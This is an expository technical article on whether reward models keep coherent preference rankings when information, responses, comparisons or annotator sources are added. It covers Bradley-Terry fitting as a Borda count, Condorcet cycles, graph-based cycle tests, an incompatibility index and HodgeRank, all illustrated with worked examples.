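# Do Reward Models Keep Consistent Preferences as Information, Options and Sources Are Added?

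## How reward models rank responses, and four ways to extend what they know

A reward model is a function, in practice a neural network, that ranks a language model's possible responses to a prompt by giving each one a single number. Developers train it on comparisons in which a person or another language model marks the better of two responses. Its scores then replace these judgments, most often in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the stage of training that shifts a language model toward responses with high scores.

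The comparisons used to train a reward model cover a tiny part of what it will later have to rank. Users write prompts with more information, new responses join the old ones, and developers collect more labels from more people. Whether the ranking stays coherent after these additions is a question partly for statistics and partly for voting theory. Voting theorists have studied since the 18th century how a group can lack a consistent ranking even when each of its members has one.

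### From comparisons to scores

A reward model assigns a score $r(x,y)$ to a response $y$ to a prompt $x$. The data are triples $(x, y^+, y^-)$ of a prompt, the preferred response and the rejected one. In the standard recipe, which *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) sets out, a transformer processes the prompt with each response, and its output at the last token is the score. For example, the reward model in *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) is a 72-billion-parameter language model with a single linear layer on top that turns its last internal state into a number. It was trained for one pass over human preference data.

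What connects scores to comparisons is the Bradley-Terry model, which makes the chance of preferring one response to another depend only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

When two responses have equal scores, each has an even chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response about a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it about 88%. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change these probabilities. Developers fit the scores by maximum likelihood, choosing the values that make the recorded labels most probable. This is equivalent to minimising the sum of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-))$ over the data.

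*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) sets out the assumptions about annotators that this formula requires: each response has a fixed true value, each annotator judges a response by that value plus a personal bias, and the difference between an annotator's biases on two responses follows a logistic distribution. These assumptions are strong because preference labels are judgments that people make under instructions, time pressure and cultural habits, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cautions, and two reasonable annotators may disagree.

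How much a ranking error matters depends on how the reward model is used. As Sun and colleagues point out, a developer who only wants to pick the best of several responses needs the order and can ignore the size of the gaps. The gaps also matter in RLHF, because the ideal result of that training multiplies each response's original probability by $\exp(\beta r)$, where $r$ is the response's reward and $\beta$ sets how strongly the training favors higher rewards. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) observe in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that with a large $\beta$, even a small gap can move a lot of probability. Swapping two nearly tied responses can therefore do harm.

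### Why the fitted order is a Borda order

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* entry defines an ordering as a relation that ranks any two distinct alternatives, never ranks an alternative above itself, and is transitive, meaning that if A is above B and B is above C, then A is above C. A cycle violates transitivity by ranking A over B, B over C and C over A, or by forming a longer loop of the same kind. An alternative's Borda score is its total or average share of wins over all the others. A Condorcet winner beats each of the other alternatives by majority.

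Now suppose annotators compare every pair of responses to one prompt $n$ times, and let $W_i$ be the number of comparisons that response $i$ wins. Setting the derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to $r_i$ to zero gives

$$W_i = n \sum_{j \neq i} \sigma(r_i - r_j).$$

The left side is the number of wins observed for a response, and the right side is the number predicted by the fitted scores. At the optimum, the two are equal for every response. If we add to both sides the $n/2$ wins that a response would get against a copy of itself, the right side becomes $n f(r_i)$, where $f(t) = \sum_j \sigma(t - r_j)$. The function $f$ is the same for every response and increases with $t$, so a response with more wins has a higher score. Since every response was in the same number of comparisons, ranking by fitted score gives the same order as ranking by Borda score.

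Halpern and colleagues prove a more general version, in which the comparison candidates come from any fixed distribution, and trace the underlying identity to Zermelo. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) introduced the result to RLHF in *Distributional Preference Learning*.

It does not pick the Condorcet winner in every case. Here is an example of Condorcet's own, with 81 voters, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy:

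| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 30 | A, B, C |
| 1 | A, C, B |
| 29 | B, A, C |
| 10 | B, C, A |
| 10 | C, A, B |
| 1 | C, B, A |

A beats B by 41 to 40 and C by 60 to 21, so A is the Condorcet winner. But B beats C by 69 to 12, so B has 109 wins in all, A has 101 and C has 33. A Bradley-Terry fit to these votes puts C at 0, A at about 1.29 and B at about 1.44. The fit predicts that A beats B 46% of the time, but A won 51%.

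The equivalence with Borda holds exactly only for an idealised fit, and it depends on each pair being compared equally often. Suppose A has won 6 of 10 comparisons with B, B has won 9 of 10 with C, and nobody has compared A with C. The fit can reproduce both results exactly, so it ranks A above B and B above C, even though B has won a larger share of its comparisons (13 of 20) than A has (6 of 10).

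A finite fit may also not exist. *Neural Bradley-Terry Rating* (2023) explains that if a response has won at least once and never lost, its maximum-likelihood score goes to infinity. Siththaranjan and colleagues avoid this with a small penalty on large scores.

The bigger gap between theory and practice is the sparsity of the data. The leaderboard that Sun and colleagues use for contrast had more than 1.7 million comparisons for 130 language models. In a typical preference dataset, each response appears in only one comparison, so $N$ responses give $N/2$ comparisons. That is too few to estimate a separate score for each response, so the network has to infer scores from features of the text, using the same parameters for every response. The Borda order is therefore the method's target given enough data and a flexible enough network, and any particular reward model may not match it.

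### Cycles in the data, none in the scores

Condorcet's best-known observation, in his *Essay* of 1785, was that majority preferences can be inconsistent even when each individual's preferences are consistent. The simplest case has three voters, who rank the options A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two voters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the majority preference is a cycle and there is no Condorcet winner.

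**A reward model cannot reproduce this cycle on a fixed prompt.** It gives each response a number, so if $r(x,A) > r(x,B)$ and $r(x,B) > r(x,C)$, then $r(x,A) > r(x,C)$, whatever data it was trained on. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to the three voters gives all three responses equal scores, because each wins 3 of its 6 comparisons. The fitted model therefore predicts an even chance for each pair, although the voters split two to one. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) shows that this limit applies to any reward model that assigns scores, not only Bradley-Terry. If there are no exact ties, scores can agree with every majority preference if and only if those preferences contain no cycle.

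A pairwise preference model instead takes two responses and outputs a preference between them. Its form allows these preferences to be cyclic, so it can rank A above B, B above C, and C above A.

It follows that looking for cycles in a reward model's scores on one prompt is a waste of time: there will never be any. Incoherence has to show up somewhere else. It can lie between the reward model and the data behind it, as with the three voters. Or it can lie between two orderings, each transitive by itself, from before and after an addition to what the ranking rests on. (Whether a whole set of such orderings fits into one global ranking is a further question, with tests of its own.)

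### Four ways to extend a ranking

An extension adds context, alternatives, comparisons or sources. If it changes which of two responses ranks higher, that is a reversal.

Context is the easiest to add because it needs no retraining. The context goes in the prompt, and the model scores the same responses again. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose developers ask users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. If 80% of users have high incomes and prefer other content, a reward model fitted to the pooled answers ranks the Pell Grant response low. Adding to the prompt that the student's family has a low income may reverse the order.

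Adding an alternative doesn't change a trained reward model's scores, because the model scores each response without reference to the others. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists this independent scoring among the limitations of the Bradley-Terry approach. The ranking can change, however, when developers add the new response to the training comparisons and refit the model. In the example of the 81 voters, the fit ranks A above B, 41 to 40, when those are the only options. When C is added, B moves ahead of A, though no voter has changed their mind about the two. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar effect on public leaderboards of language models, where votes on a new entrant shift the fitted scores of existing models.

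More comparisons among the same responses can do this too. In the case above, nobody had compared A with C. If annotators now do so ten times and A wins 6, all pairs have been compared equally often, and B has 13 wins, A has 12 and C has 5. B overtakes A even though nobody has compared the two again.

The last kind of extension adds a source: an annotator, a group, a dataset, a judge model or another reward model. Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset combines comparisons that raters judged for helpfulness with comparisons they judged for harmlessness. A reward model fitted to the helpfulness comparisons might rank a detailed answer to a dangerous question above a refusal, and the harmlessness comparisons could reverse that order. An aggregator is any rule or model that turns the preferences of several sources into one ranking, so it has to settle such conflicts. In a single reward model, the Bradley-Terry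 fit is the aggregator.

### When a reversal is justified

Some reversals are correct. The Pell Grant response should move up once the prompt mentions a low income, but the same swap would be an error if the added sentence were about the student's favourite colour. Counting reversals doesn't distinguish these cases, so a test of coherence needs a standard, fixed in advance, for what an extension should and shouldn't change.

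The literature has such a standard for one kind of added alternative, approximate clones, which are responses that say nearly the same thing in slightly different words. Halpern and colleagues take it from work by Procaccia and others. If a new response is close enough to an old one, the two should get nearly equal scores, and the scores of all existing responses should barely change. The reasoning is that the number of paraphrases in a dataset depends on how someone sampled it and is weak evidence of what people prefer.

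That standard does not apply to the 81 voters, because C is not a clone of A or B, so judging the switch to B requires taking a position. On Borda's view, the switch is correct because the contests with C are evidence of B's broader support. Others would require the order of A and B to depend only on how voters rank A against B, a condition called the independence of irrelevant alternatives. The Borda count violates this condition (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Social Choice Theory*), and Arrow's impossibility theorem shows that no rule can satisfy it together with the theorem's other axioms.

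The extra comparisons between A and C are just as hard to judge. The earlier fit predicted that A would beat C about 93% of the time, but A won only 60%, so under the Bradley-Terry model A should be rated lower than before. Yet A has now beaten both rivals head to head, and adding its comparisons with C moved it out of first place. How to judge the effect of the added harmlessness data depends on what the developers meant that data to govern, which the labels do not record.

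Researchers disagree about the standard mostly because they disagree about what conflicting labels are. One view, which matches the assumptions Sun and colleagues set out, is that there is one true ranking and conflicts are noise that more data should average out. Siththaranjan and colleagues attribute conflicts to unstated context, because preferences that look contradictory when pooled may be consistent once one knows who judged and by what criterion. Liu and colleagues treat majority cycles as real features of a population's preferences, so a model that cannot represent them misrepresents the preferences of the people it learned from. Halpern and colleagues treat fitting the model as choosing a voting rule, which one should defend or replace based on the properties one wants a collective ranking to have.

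## Testing whether partial orderings fit into one ranking

Whether a set of preferences conflicts is a matter of logic, so researchers can agree on it even if they disagree about what the conflict means. Each source usually orders only some of the alternatives. A global ranking orders all of them and agrees with every source's partial ordering. An exact test that takes little computation can determine whether such a ranking exists. Comparing the sources only two at a time can miss a conflict, even with just three sources and three alternatives.

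### Three sources that never contradict each other

Suppose three teams of annotators judge responses to a question about a risky chemistry experiment. Response A is a detailed answer, B is a brief one, and C is a refusal. The first team compares only A and B and prefers A. The second compares only B and C and prefers B. The third, whose instructions stress safety, compares only A and C and prefers C.

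The first and second teams share only B, the second and third share only C, and the first and third share only A. Two teams can't disagree about how to order a single response, so every pairwise check passes. But a ranking that agrees with the first two teams must put A above B and B above C, and therefore A above C. The third team puts C above A, so no global ranking agrees with all three.

Sargsyan (2026) gives this example, without the chemistry, in *Localizing Preference Aggregation Conflicts* to show what pairwise checks miss. Removing any one of the three orderings leaves two that fit together, so no single team is the outlier. In Condorcet's example, by contrast, three voters each rank all three options, and any two of them disagree about some pair.

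A reward model trained on these labels would still produce scores. If each team supplies the same number of labels, the Bradley-Terry fit ties all three responses, as it does for Condorcet's voters. If the first two teams supply 100 labels each and the third supplies 10, the fit scores A about 2.2 above B and B about 2.2 above C. It gives C about a 1% chance of beating A, although C won all ten of their comparisons. The relative sizes of the teams' datasets determine this ranking, and a developer could not tell from the scores alone that the teams' labels conflict.

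### Drawing arrows and looking for a cycle

The exact test works on the alternatives and puts all the preferences into one picture:

1. Draw a point for each alternative.
2. For each preference, draw an arrow from the preferred alternative to the other. An ordering of $k$ alternatives needs only $k-1$ arrows, from each alternative to the next, because the rest follow.
3. Find an alternative that no arrow points to. Give it the next place in the ranking, then erase it and its arrows.
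4. Repeat step 3 until no alternatives remain, or until every remaining one has an arrow pointing to it.

If the alternatives run out, the order of removal is a global ranking, since every arrow runs from an alternative removed earlier to one removed later. If the procedure gets stuck, every remaining alternative has an incoming arrow from another remaining alternative that some source prefers to it. A walk backwards along these arrows can therefore always continue, and because there are finitely many alternatives, it must eventually return to one it has already visited, which completes a cycle. No ranking can respect a cycle, because an alternative in it would have to rank above itself. So a global ranking exists if and only if the arrows contain no directed cycle. Sargsyan proves this for any number of sources.

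Suppose three sources give the orderings A, B, C; B, C, D; and C, D, A. The arrows are A→B, B→C, C→D and D→A. Every alternative has an arrow pointing to it, so the procedure gets stuck before removing any. Changing the third ordering to A, C, D replaces D→A with A→C, and the procedure then removes A, B, C and D in that order.

That ranking is the only one that fits, because an arrow joins each alternative to the next. Usually several rankings fit, and counting them all is #P-complete, meaning that no known method is fast in every case. The two arrows A→B and C→D on their own allow six rankings, and the test returns one of them. Passing the test therefore doesn't determine how to rank alternatives that no chain of arrows connects. A reward model ranks these alternatives by whatever its network infers from the text.

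The test itself is fast. The number of arrows is at most the number of alternatives times the number of sources, and the search takes time proportional to that. Trying every ranking of 10 alternatives would mean checking 3,628,800 of them. With five sources and 12 alternatives, Sargsyan's implementation took about 1 millisecond, against an estimated 2.7 minutes for trying every ranking. (With six alternatives, brute force was faster.)

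**Adding sources can never repair a cycle under this test.** New sources, comparisons and alternatives can add arrows but don't remove any, so existing cycles remain. More data can turn a pass into a fail, but a fail stands until someone discards or reverses a preference, or decides that two preferences answered different questions and don't belong in the same picture. Choosing what to discard is much harder than detecting a cycle. Finding the smallest set of arrows whose removal breaks all cycles is NP-hard, as Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008) point out in *Statistical Ranking and Combinatorial Hodge Theory*, so no known method does it efficiently in every case.

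This test treats every preference as binding, so if one annotator prefers A to B and another prefers B to A, the two arrows already form a cycle of length two. A developer who expects annotators to disagree can instead draw one arrow per pair, in the direction most of them prefer. Liu and colleagues' result implies that the test then shows whether any reward model can match the majorities. With majority arrows, adding sources can remove a cycle. If two voters with the ranking A, B, C join Condorcet's three, A beats B by 4 to 1, B beats C by 4 to 1, and A beats C by 3 to 2. The cycle disappears because the two voters who prefer C to A are now outvoted.

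Neither version of the test is very informative on a typical preference dataset. If each response appears in only one comparison, no two arrows meet, so no cycle can form. Such a dataset passes automatically, so passing is no evidence that the people who made the comparisons have coherent preferences. The test becomes informative when the same responses appear in several comparisons, as they do when developers pool several judges' rankings of one set of responses.

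### Counting conflicts between sources

A cycle shows that the preferences don't fit into one ranking, but a developer may also want to know which sources to talk to. A framework by Sargsyan, of Academia Sinica in Taipei, is designed to identify them. It was first posted in December 2025 and revised in July 2026, and it draws on sheaf theory, the branch of mathematics that studies when data attached to overlapping parts of a space fit together.

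In this framework the points are sources, not alternatives. Each source holds one ordering of the alternatives it covers. A line joins two sources that share an alternative and ought to agree. To check a line, cross out of both orderings everything that the other source does not cover, and compare what is left. Mathematicians call this crossing-out restriction. If $\sigma_u$ and $\sigma_v$ are the orderings of two sources and $\mathcal{A}_{uv}$ is the set of alternatives they share, the line between them is in conflict when

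$$\sigma_u|_{\mathcal{A}_{uv}} \neq \sigma_v|_{\mathcal{A}_{uv}}.$$

The Incompatibility Index is the number of conflicting lines. For the orderings A, B, C; B, C, D; and C, D, A, the first and second sources share B and C and agree on their order, as the second and third do for C and D. The first and third share A and C but disagree on their order, so the index is 1. For the three teams of annotators, the index is 0.

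Sargsyan acknowledges that the index certifies little. It counts disagreements and is not a cohomological invariant, a quantity topologists use to measure how local data fail to fit together globally. The paper concedes that computing this count on a fixed set of sources doesn't require the language of sheaves. An index of 0 guarantees that sources agree wherever they overlap, but not that a global ranking exists. The terminology makes this easy to miss, since the framework calls any set of orderings with index 0 a "global section". The three teams therefore have a global section but no global ranking. Checking overlaps among three sources at a time would not help, because each pair already shares whatever all three share.

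Merging sources makes it possible to find the conflicts that pairwise checks miss. Sargsyan replaces several sources with one whose possible orderings are all those that agree with every original source. The arrow test finds these orderings when it is applied to the original sources' arrows together. If the arrows form a cycle, the merged source has no possible ordering (in the paper's terms, an empty stalk). Merging all three teams produces such a cycle. Merging only the first two leaves one possible ordering, A, B, C. This merged source shares both A and C with the third team but ranks them differently, so a pairwise check now finds the conflict. Sargsyan also proves that the outcome depends only on which sources end up together, not on the sequence of merges.

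Merging sources can lower the index without resolving any disagreement. Condorcet's three voters have an index of 3, since every pair disagrees. If two of them merge, the combined source has no possible ordering. By convention, the index skips any line that ends at such a source, so it falls to 0. A developer who pooled annotators into groups and tracked only the index would miss the conflict. The index is safe to use only alongside a list of merged sources that have no possible ordering.

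The index measures how much sources disagree, not whether their combined preference is cyclic, so it can also rise while a majority cycle weakens. Sargsyan adds a fourth voter with the same ranking as the first of Condorcet's three. The index rises from 3 to 5 because the new voter disagrees with the second and third voters wherever the first does, but the vote between C and A, which C had won 2 to 1, is now tied.

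#### What the simulations found

All of Sargsyan's data are synthetic, and the paper tests no reward model. In the first experiment, each source drew one of the six rankings of three alternatives at random, with 200,000 trials for each arrangement of lines. Two such rankings match one time in six, so five-sixths of the lines should conflict on average, as they did in the simulations. All sources had the same ranking in about 2.8% of trials with three sources, 0.46% with four and 0.08% with five. The number of lines did not affect these rates. With four sources, the expected index rises from 2.5 with three lines to 5 with six, though both arrangements are equally likely to be consistent. Comparing the index across datasets with different patterns of overlap can therefore mislead.

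In a second experiment, Sargsyan gradually moved three sources from a Condorcet cycle to a shared reference ranking while lowering the noise. Each source drew its ordering from a Mallows model, in which a ranking becomes less likely with every pair it swaps relative to the source's reference ranking. With 500 draws at each setting, the average index fell from 2.52 to 0.88, and the share of fully consistent draws rose from about 2% to about 58%. About two in five draws still contained a conflict when all three sources had the same reference ranking and little noise. When every source ranks everything, the strict test requires identical rankings, so a single swapped pair fails it. Statistical tests are needed to distinguish such noise from real differences between sources.

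In a larger example with 50 sources and 8 alternatives, 174 of 179 lines were in conflict, and merging five randomly chosen sources produced a cycle. When the sources ranked the 8 alternatives uniformly at random, every merge of between 3 and 50 sources failed. This outcome was close to certain, since two random rankings of 8 alternatives have a 1 in 40,320 chance of matching. The experiments are a good check on the code and show how fast it runs, but they don't measure how often real annotators or reward models conflict.

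Applying the framework to real preference data would also require deciding which sources ought to agree, a choice Sargsyan lists among the limitations. In HH-RLHF, drawing a line to connect the helpfulness raters with the harmlessness raters would treat their differences as errors to fix. Leaving the line out would treat the two groups as answering separate questions, and the mathematics works equally well either way.

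### HodgeRank and the size of an inconsistency

HodgeRank, which Jiang and colleagues introduced, again uses points to represent alternatives, and it assigns a number to each compared pair. Let $X(i,j)$ be the margin by which people prefer $i$ to $j$, so that $X(j,i) = -X(i,j)$. The margin can be the average difference in their ratings, the difference between their shares of wins, or the logarithm of the odds that $i$ beats $j$.

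If the margins between alternatives come from scores, so that $X(i,j) = s_i - s_j$, they add up to zero around any closed loop. If the sum around some loop is not zero, the margins have a cyclic component that no set of scores can reproduce. When the margins are log odds, a set of scores fits them exactly if and only if the Bradley-Terry model reproduces every observed share of wins.

HodgeRank finds the scores that come closest to the data by minimising

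$$\sum_{\{i,j\}} w_{ij}\,\big(s_i - s_j - X(i,j)\big)^2,$$

where the sum runs over the compared pairs and $w_{ij}$ is the number of comparisons for the pair. The fitted differences $s_i - s_j$ are the consistent part. The remainder is pure circulation, with as much flowing into each alternative as out of it. It splits further into a part made up of circulation around triangles, meaning sets of three alternatives that people have compared in all three pairs, and a part that adds up to zero on every triangle and runs only around longer loops. Mathematicians call the three parts the gradient, the curl and the harmonic component. They are at right angles to each other, so their squared sizes add up to the squared size of the whole flow, and each part has a definite percentage of it.

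When people have compared every pair equally often, an alternative's HodgeRank score is the sum of its margins over the others, divided by the number of alternatives. If the margins are win shares, these scores give the Borda order, as does an idealised Bradley-Terry fit on such data. HodgeRank also produces a remainder, which Jiang and colleagues call a "certificate of reliability". The smaller the remainder, the better a single ranking accounts for the comparisons.

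We can check a triangle by adding the margins around it: $X(A,B) + X(B,C) + X(C,A)$. If every margin is $1$ or $-1$, the absolute value of this sum is 3 when the three alternatives form a cycle and 1 when they are in a consistent order.

HodgeRank can report inconsistency even when a single ranking fits every comparison. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each by 1. Scores that put A above B by 1 and B above C by 1 would have to put A above C by 2. The best-fitting scores are 2/3 for A, 0 for B and −2/3 for C, which leave one-ninth of the squared flow unexplained, so HodgeRank reports an inconsistency of 11%. A non-zero remainder means that the margins aren't all differences between scores, and only the arrow test shows whether the order itself is cyclic.

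### A loop with no triangle to inspect

Suppose annotators prefer A to B, B to C, C to D, and D to A, each by a margin of 1, and nobody has compared A with C or B with D. If scores existed that matched these margins, adding the four differences would give

$$(s_A - s_B) + (s_B - s_C) + (s_C - s_D) + (s_D - s_A) = 4.$$

But every score on the left appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so the left side is 0. *Hodge Laplacians on Graphs* (Lim, 2015) works through the same loop with margins of 2. The curl is zero despite the obvious circulation, because curl is defined on triangles and this graph has none. Lim warns that expecting a nonzero curl here is a common mistake. The consistent part is also zero, because each alternative wins once and loses once by the same margin, which makes the best-fitting scores all equal. The whole flow is therefore in the third component.

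Now the annotators compare A with C and prefer A by 1. This gives two triangles, with the sums

$$X(A,B) + X(B,C) + X(C,A) = 1 + 1 - 1 = 1,$$
$$X(A,C) + X(C,D) + X(D,A) = 1 + 1 + 1 = 3.$$

The triangle ACD is a cycle. Solving for the scores again gives 1/4 for A, 0 for B and D, and −1/4 for C.

| | Four comparisons | After adding A over C |
|---|---|---|
| Triangle sums | no triangles | ABC: 1, ACD: 3 |
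| Consistent part | 0% | 10% |
| Circulation in triangles | 0% | 90% |
| Circulation in no triangle | 100% | 0% |

The conflict was already present in the first four comparisons, where the arrow test would have found the cycle. The new comparison made it possible to detect the conflict by checking triangles, and the opposite result would have done so too. If C had beaten A by 1, the sums would have been 3 for ABC and 1 for ACD, and a tie would have made both sums 2. The two sums always total 4, the sum around the outer loop, because the margin between A and C is added to one and subtracted from the other.

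A developer who read only the scores would see all four responses tied before the fifth comparison and A in first place after it, even though D beat A by as much as A beat B or C. Only the 90% in the remainder gives a reason to distrust this ranking.

Jiang and colleagues suggest, as a loose guide, that circulation in triangles affects alternatives that are close together in the ranking. People may have no consistent order among hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas, or among caviar, foie gras and truffles, and still almost all prefer the second group to the first. In that case, only the broad ranking is reliable. Circulation outside triangles would affect alternatives that are far apart. But in the loop above, the same four preferences moved from one category to the other when annotators compared a single new pair, so the split depends on which pairs people compared as well as on what they prefer.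 A large amount of circulation outside triangles is better evidence of missing comparisons than of disagreement about the broad ranking.

### When checking triangles is enough

The four-alternative cycle could exist without a three-way cycle only because two pairs had no comparison. If every pair has a comparison and there are no ties, any cycle guarantees a three-way cycle.

To see why, take a cycle of four or more alternatives, in which $x_1$ beats $x_2$, $x_2$ beats $x_3$, and so on until the last beats $x_1$. $x_1$ and $x_3$ have also been compared. If $x_3$ won, then $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ form a three-way cycle. If $x_1$ won, removing $x_2$ leaves a cycle with one alternative fewer. Each step either finds a three-way cycle or shortens the cycle, so repeating it must end in a three-way cycle.

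With complete data it's even possible to count the three-way cycles without inspecting any triangle. Jiang and colleagues quote a formula by Kendall and Smith for $n$ alternatives with margins of 1 or −1:

$$N = \frac{n(n^2-1)}{24} - \frac{1}{8}\sum_i \Big(\sum_j X(i,j)\Big)^2.$$

The inner sum is an alternative's wins minus its losses. If the annotators in the example above also compare B with D and prefer B, then A and B each have two wins and one loss, and C and D each have one win and two losses. The formula then gives $2.5 - 0.5 = 2$ cycles, which are ACD and ABD. The more evenly the wins are spread, the more cycles there must be. Win totals are therefore enough to detect cyclic preferences if every pair has been compared.

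Missing comparisons are not always a problem. The argument above still holds if every loop of four or more alternatives has a chord, which is a comparison between two members that aren't neighbours in the loop. Lim calls a graph with this property chordal. If the preferences around a loop form a cycle, the chord creates a shorter cycle, whichever of the two alternatives won.

A weaker property is enough for HodgeRank. If the triangles fill every hole in the graph, all circulation shows up in triangles, and triangle sums of exactly zero guarantee that scores exist. Jiang and colleagues caution that this has no counterpart for data that record only who won. For example, a fifth response E could join the four-alternative loop and beat each of the other four by 1, with no comparison between A and C or between B and D. The four triangles, each made up of E and two neighbours in the loop, then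 fill the hole. Each triangle has a sum of 1, so its three responses are in a consistent order, yet A, B, C and D still form a cycle. A developer who checked only for three-way cycles would miss it, but the arrow test would find it because it covers cycles of any length.

Jiang and colleagues cite a result by Kahle that, in random comparison graphs, unfilled holes almost never occur when the graph is very sparse or very dense. The Netflix ratings they discuss form a dense graph. More than 99% of the possible ratings were missing, but fewer than 0.22% of the pairs of films had no viewer who had rated both. A preference dataset in which each response appears only once is very sparse and has no loops. Hidden loops are most likely between these extremes, for instance where each annotator or judge model compares a few pairs from a shared pool of responses.

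Computing the scores for $n$ alternatives takes on the order of $n^3$ operations. Separating the two kinds of circulation takes on the order of $n^9$ in the worst case, because the calculation has one unknown for each triangle, but it takes far fewer when the data are sparse. The arrow test is better for checking only whether a global ranking exists.

### Pairs of sources or pairs of alternatives

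Sargsyan's index locates conflicts among sources, while HodgeRank locates them among alternatives, so the two methods can find conflicts in quite different places in the same data. HodgeRank does this through its remainder, which has a value for every compared pair. Sargsyan presents the index as an advance because it locates a conflict, while a single number from HodgeRank shows only that one exists, but the paper's detailed comparison is fairer to HodgeRank.

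| | Arrow test | Incompatibility Index | HodgeRank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs | strict preferences | one ordering per source, and a choice of which sources should agree | a numerical margin for each compared pair |
| Locates | a cycle of alternatives | pairs of sources | pairs of alternatives |
| Can't show | how large the conflict is | a cycle spread over sources that agree in pairs | which source a conflict came from |
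| Assumes | every preference is binding | sources that share alternatives must order them the same way | margins for different pairs are on one scale |

Each assumption can fail for preference data. The index uses only order, so it stays the same however one converts preferences into numbers, but it counts a swap of two nearly equal responses as much as a complete reversal. HodgeRank can give the nearly equal pair a small weight, but its result depends on how someone turned votes into margins. HodgeRank also returns a continuous number, so a developer has to choose a threshold above which the ranking is too unreliable to use.

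A small addition to the arrow test, labelling each arrow with its source, gives some of the benefit of both. The labels on a cycle then show which sources are involved. For the three teams of annotators, they correctly show that all three are involved, which no comparison of two teams could have shown.

HodgeRank averages everyone's margins into one flow, which removes the record of who made each comparison. In *From Social to Individuals*, Xu, Xiong and colleagues (2018) object that its cycles are therefore "not user-specific", and they extend the method to show how individual annotators differ. Their model explains each annotator's comparisons by a common set of scores, that annotator's personal deviations from it, and a position bias, which is a habit of clicking the option on one side. The fitting procedure starts from the common ranking and adds deviations gradually, so the annotators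 or groups who differ most appear first. In MovieLens film ratings grouped by viewers' occupation, farmers, tradesmen and artists differed most from the common preference.

This gives a developer an explanation for the cycles, which neither the original HodgeRank nor the arrow test can give. But Xu and colleagues assume that most annotators share one ranking and that large deviations from it are rare, which the other methods don't need to assume. If half of the annotators judged by helpfulness and half by harmlessness, there would be no common ranking to deviate from.

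## The case for one ranking plus noise

Annotators make mistakes, so their labels can contain cycles even when they share one true ranking. If these mistakes cause the cycles, a model that reproduces the cycles reproduces errors. A reward model's scores rule cycles out, which is an advantage if the true preferences are transitive. In that case, a developer who finds conflicts should improve the data and keep the model.

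### Any increasing transformation keeps the best response

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model doesn't have to recover the true reward $r$, only its order. For any two distinct prompt-response pairs, the learned reward $\hat r$ should satisfy

$$\big(\hat r(x_1,y_1) - \hat r(x_2,y_2)\big)\big(r(x_1,y_1) - r(x_2,y_2)\big) > 0.$$

The product is positive when both differences have the same sign, so the two rewards put every pair in the same order. Therefore $\hat r = h(r)$ for some strictly increasing function $h$. If three responses have true rewards of 1, 2 and 3, learned rewards of −5, 0 and 100 would also make the product positive for every pair.

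Best-of-$N$ sampling generates $N$ responses and keeps the one with the highest score. An increasing function keeps the same response in first place, so $\hat r$ and $r$ select the same one. Sun and colleagues make the same claim for contextual bandits, where a system makes one choice per situation and gets an immediate reward.

The argument does not cover the usual form of RLHF, where the size of the gaps between rewards also matters. If two responses start out equally likely, $\beta = 1$, and their rewards differ by 1, the one with the higher reward ends up with a probability of 73%. A transformation that stretches the gap to 3 raises this to 95% without changing the order.

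### Near ties produce most of the noise

Suppose annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model and label each pair among three responses, A, B and C, once. If the true scores are equal, every label is a coin flip, and two of the eight possible outcomes are cycles, so a cycle appears 25% of the time. If A scores 1 above B and B scores 1 above C, the rate is about 13%. With gaps of 3, it is below 0.5%. Noise therefore produces cycles mainly among responses of similar quality, where picking the wrong one makes little difference to quality.

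Collecting more labels reduces cycles when the responses differ in quality. With 11 labels per pair and a majority vote, the 13% cycle rate falls to about 0.3%. If all three responses are equally good, cycles still occur 25% of the time, but in that case no ranking is wrong.

Sun and colleagues assume this pattern. In their model, an annotator picks the truly better response with probability $\xi(\Delta r)$, where $\Delta r$ is the gap between the true rewards and $\xi$ rises with the gap but stays between 0.5 and 1. The Bradley-Terry model is the special case $\xi = \sigma$. If the assumption holds for every pair and there are no exact ties, then with enough labels the majority will favor the better response in each pair, so the majorities can't form a cycle. Results that rest on this assumption are therefore not evidence against real majority cycles, because the assumption already excludes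 them.

It also implies that comparing similar responses wastes labels. Sun and colleagues calculate that if the true rewards of responses to a prompt are normally distributed with a variance of 1, annotators who follow the Bradley-Terry model label about 67.5% of random pairs correctly, compared with about 84% when the variance is 10. One way to get larger reward gaps is to compare responses to different prompts. In their simulations, this improved reward models most when the responses to each prompt were similar.

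### What the order-consistency bound guarantees

Nobody observes the true order, so a guarantee has to go through the labels. Sun and colleagues suppose that the learned order agrees with the labels on at least a share $1 - \delta\epsilon$ of all comparisons, where $\epsilon < 0.15$ and $0 < \delta < 1$. Then, except for gaps that account for at most a share $\delta$ of comparisons, the chance that the model picks the truly better response is at least

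$$(1-\epsilon)\,\xi(\Delta r)^2 + \epsilon\,\big(1-\xi(\Delta r)\big)^2.$$

By Markov's inequality, if the model departs from the labels on a share $\delta\epsilon$ of comparisons on average, its rate of departure can reach $\epsilon$ for at most a share $\delta$ of the gaps. For the other gaps, the model can be right either by following a correct label or by departing from a wrong one, and the proof combines these two cases.

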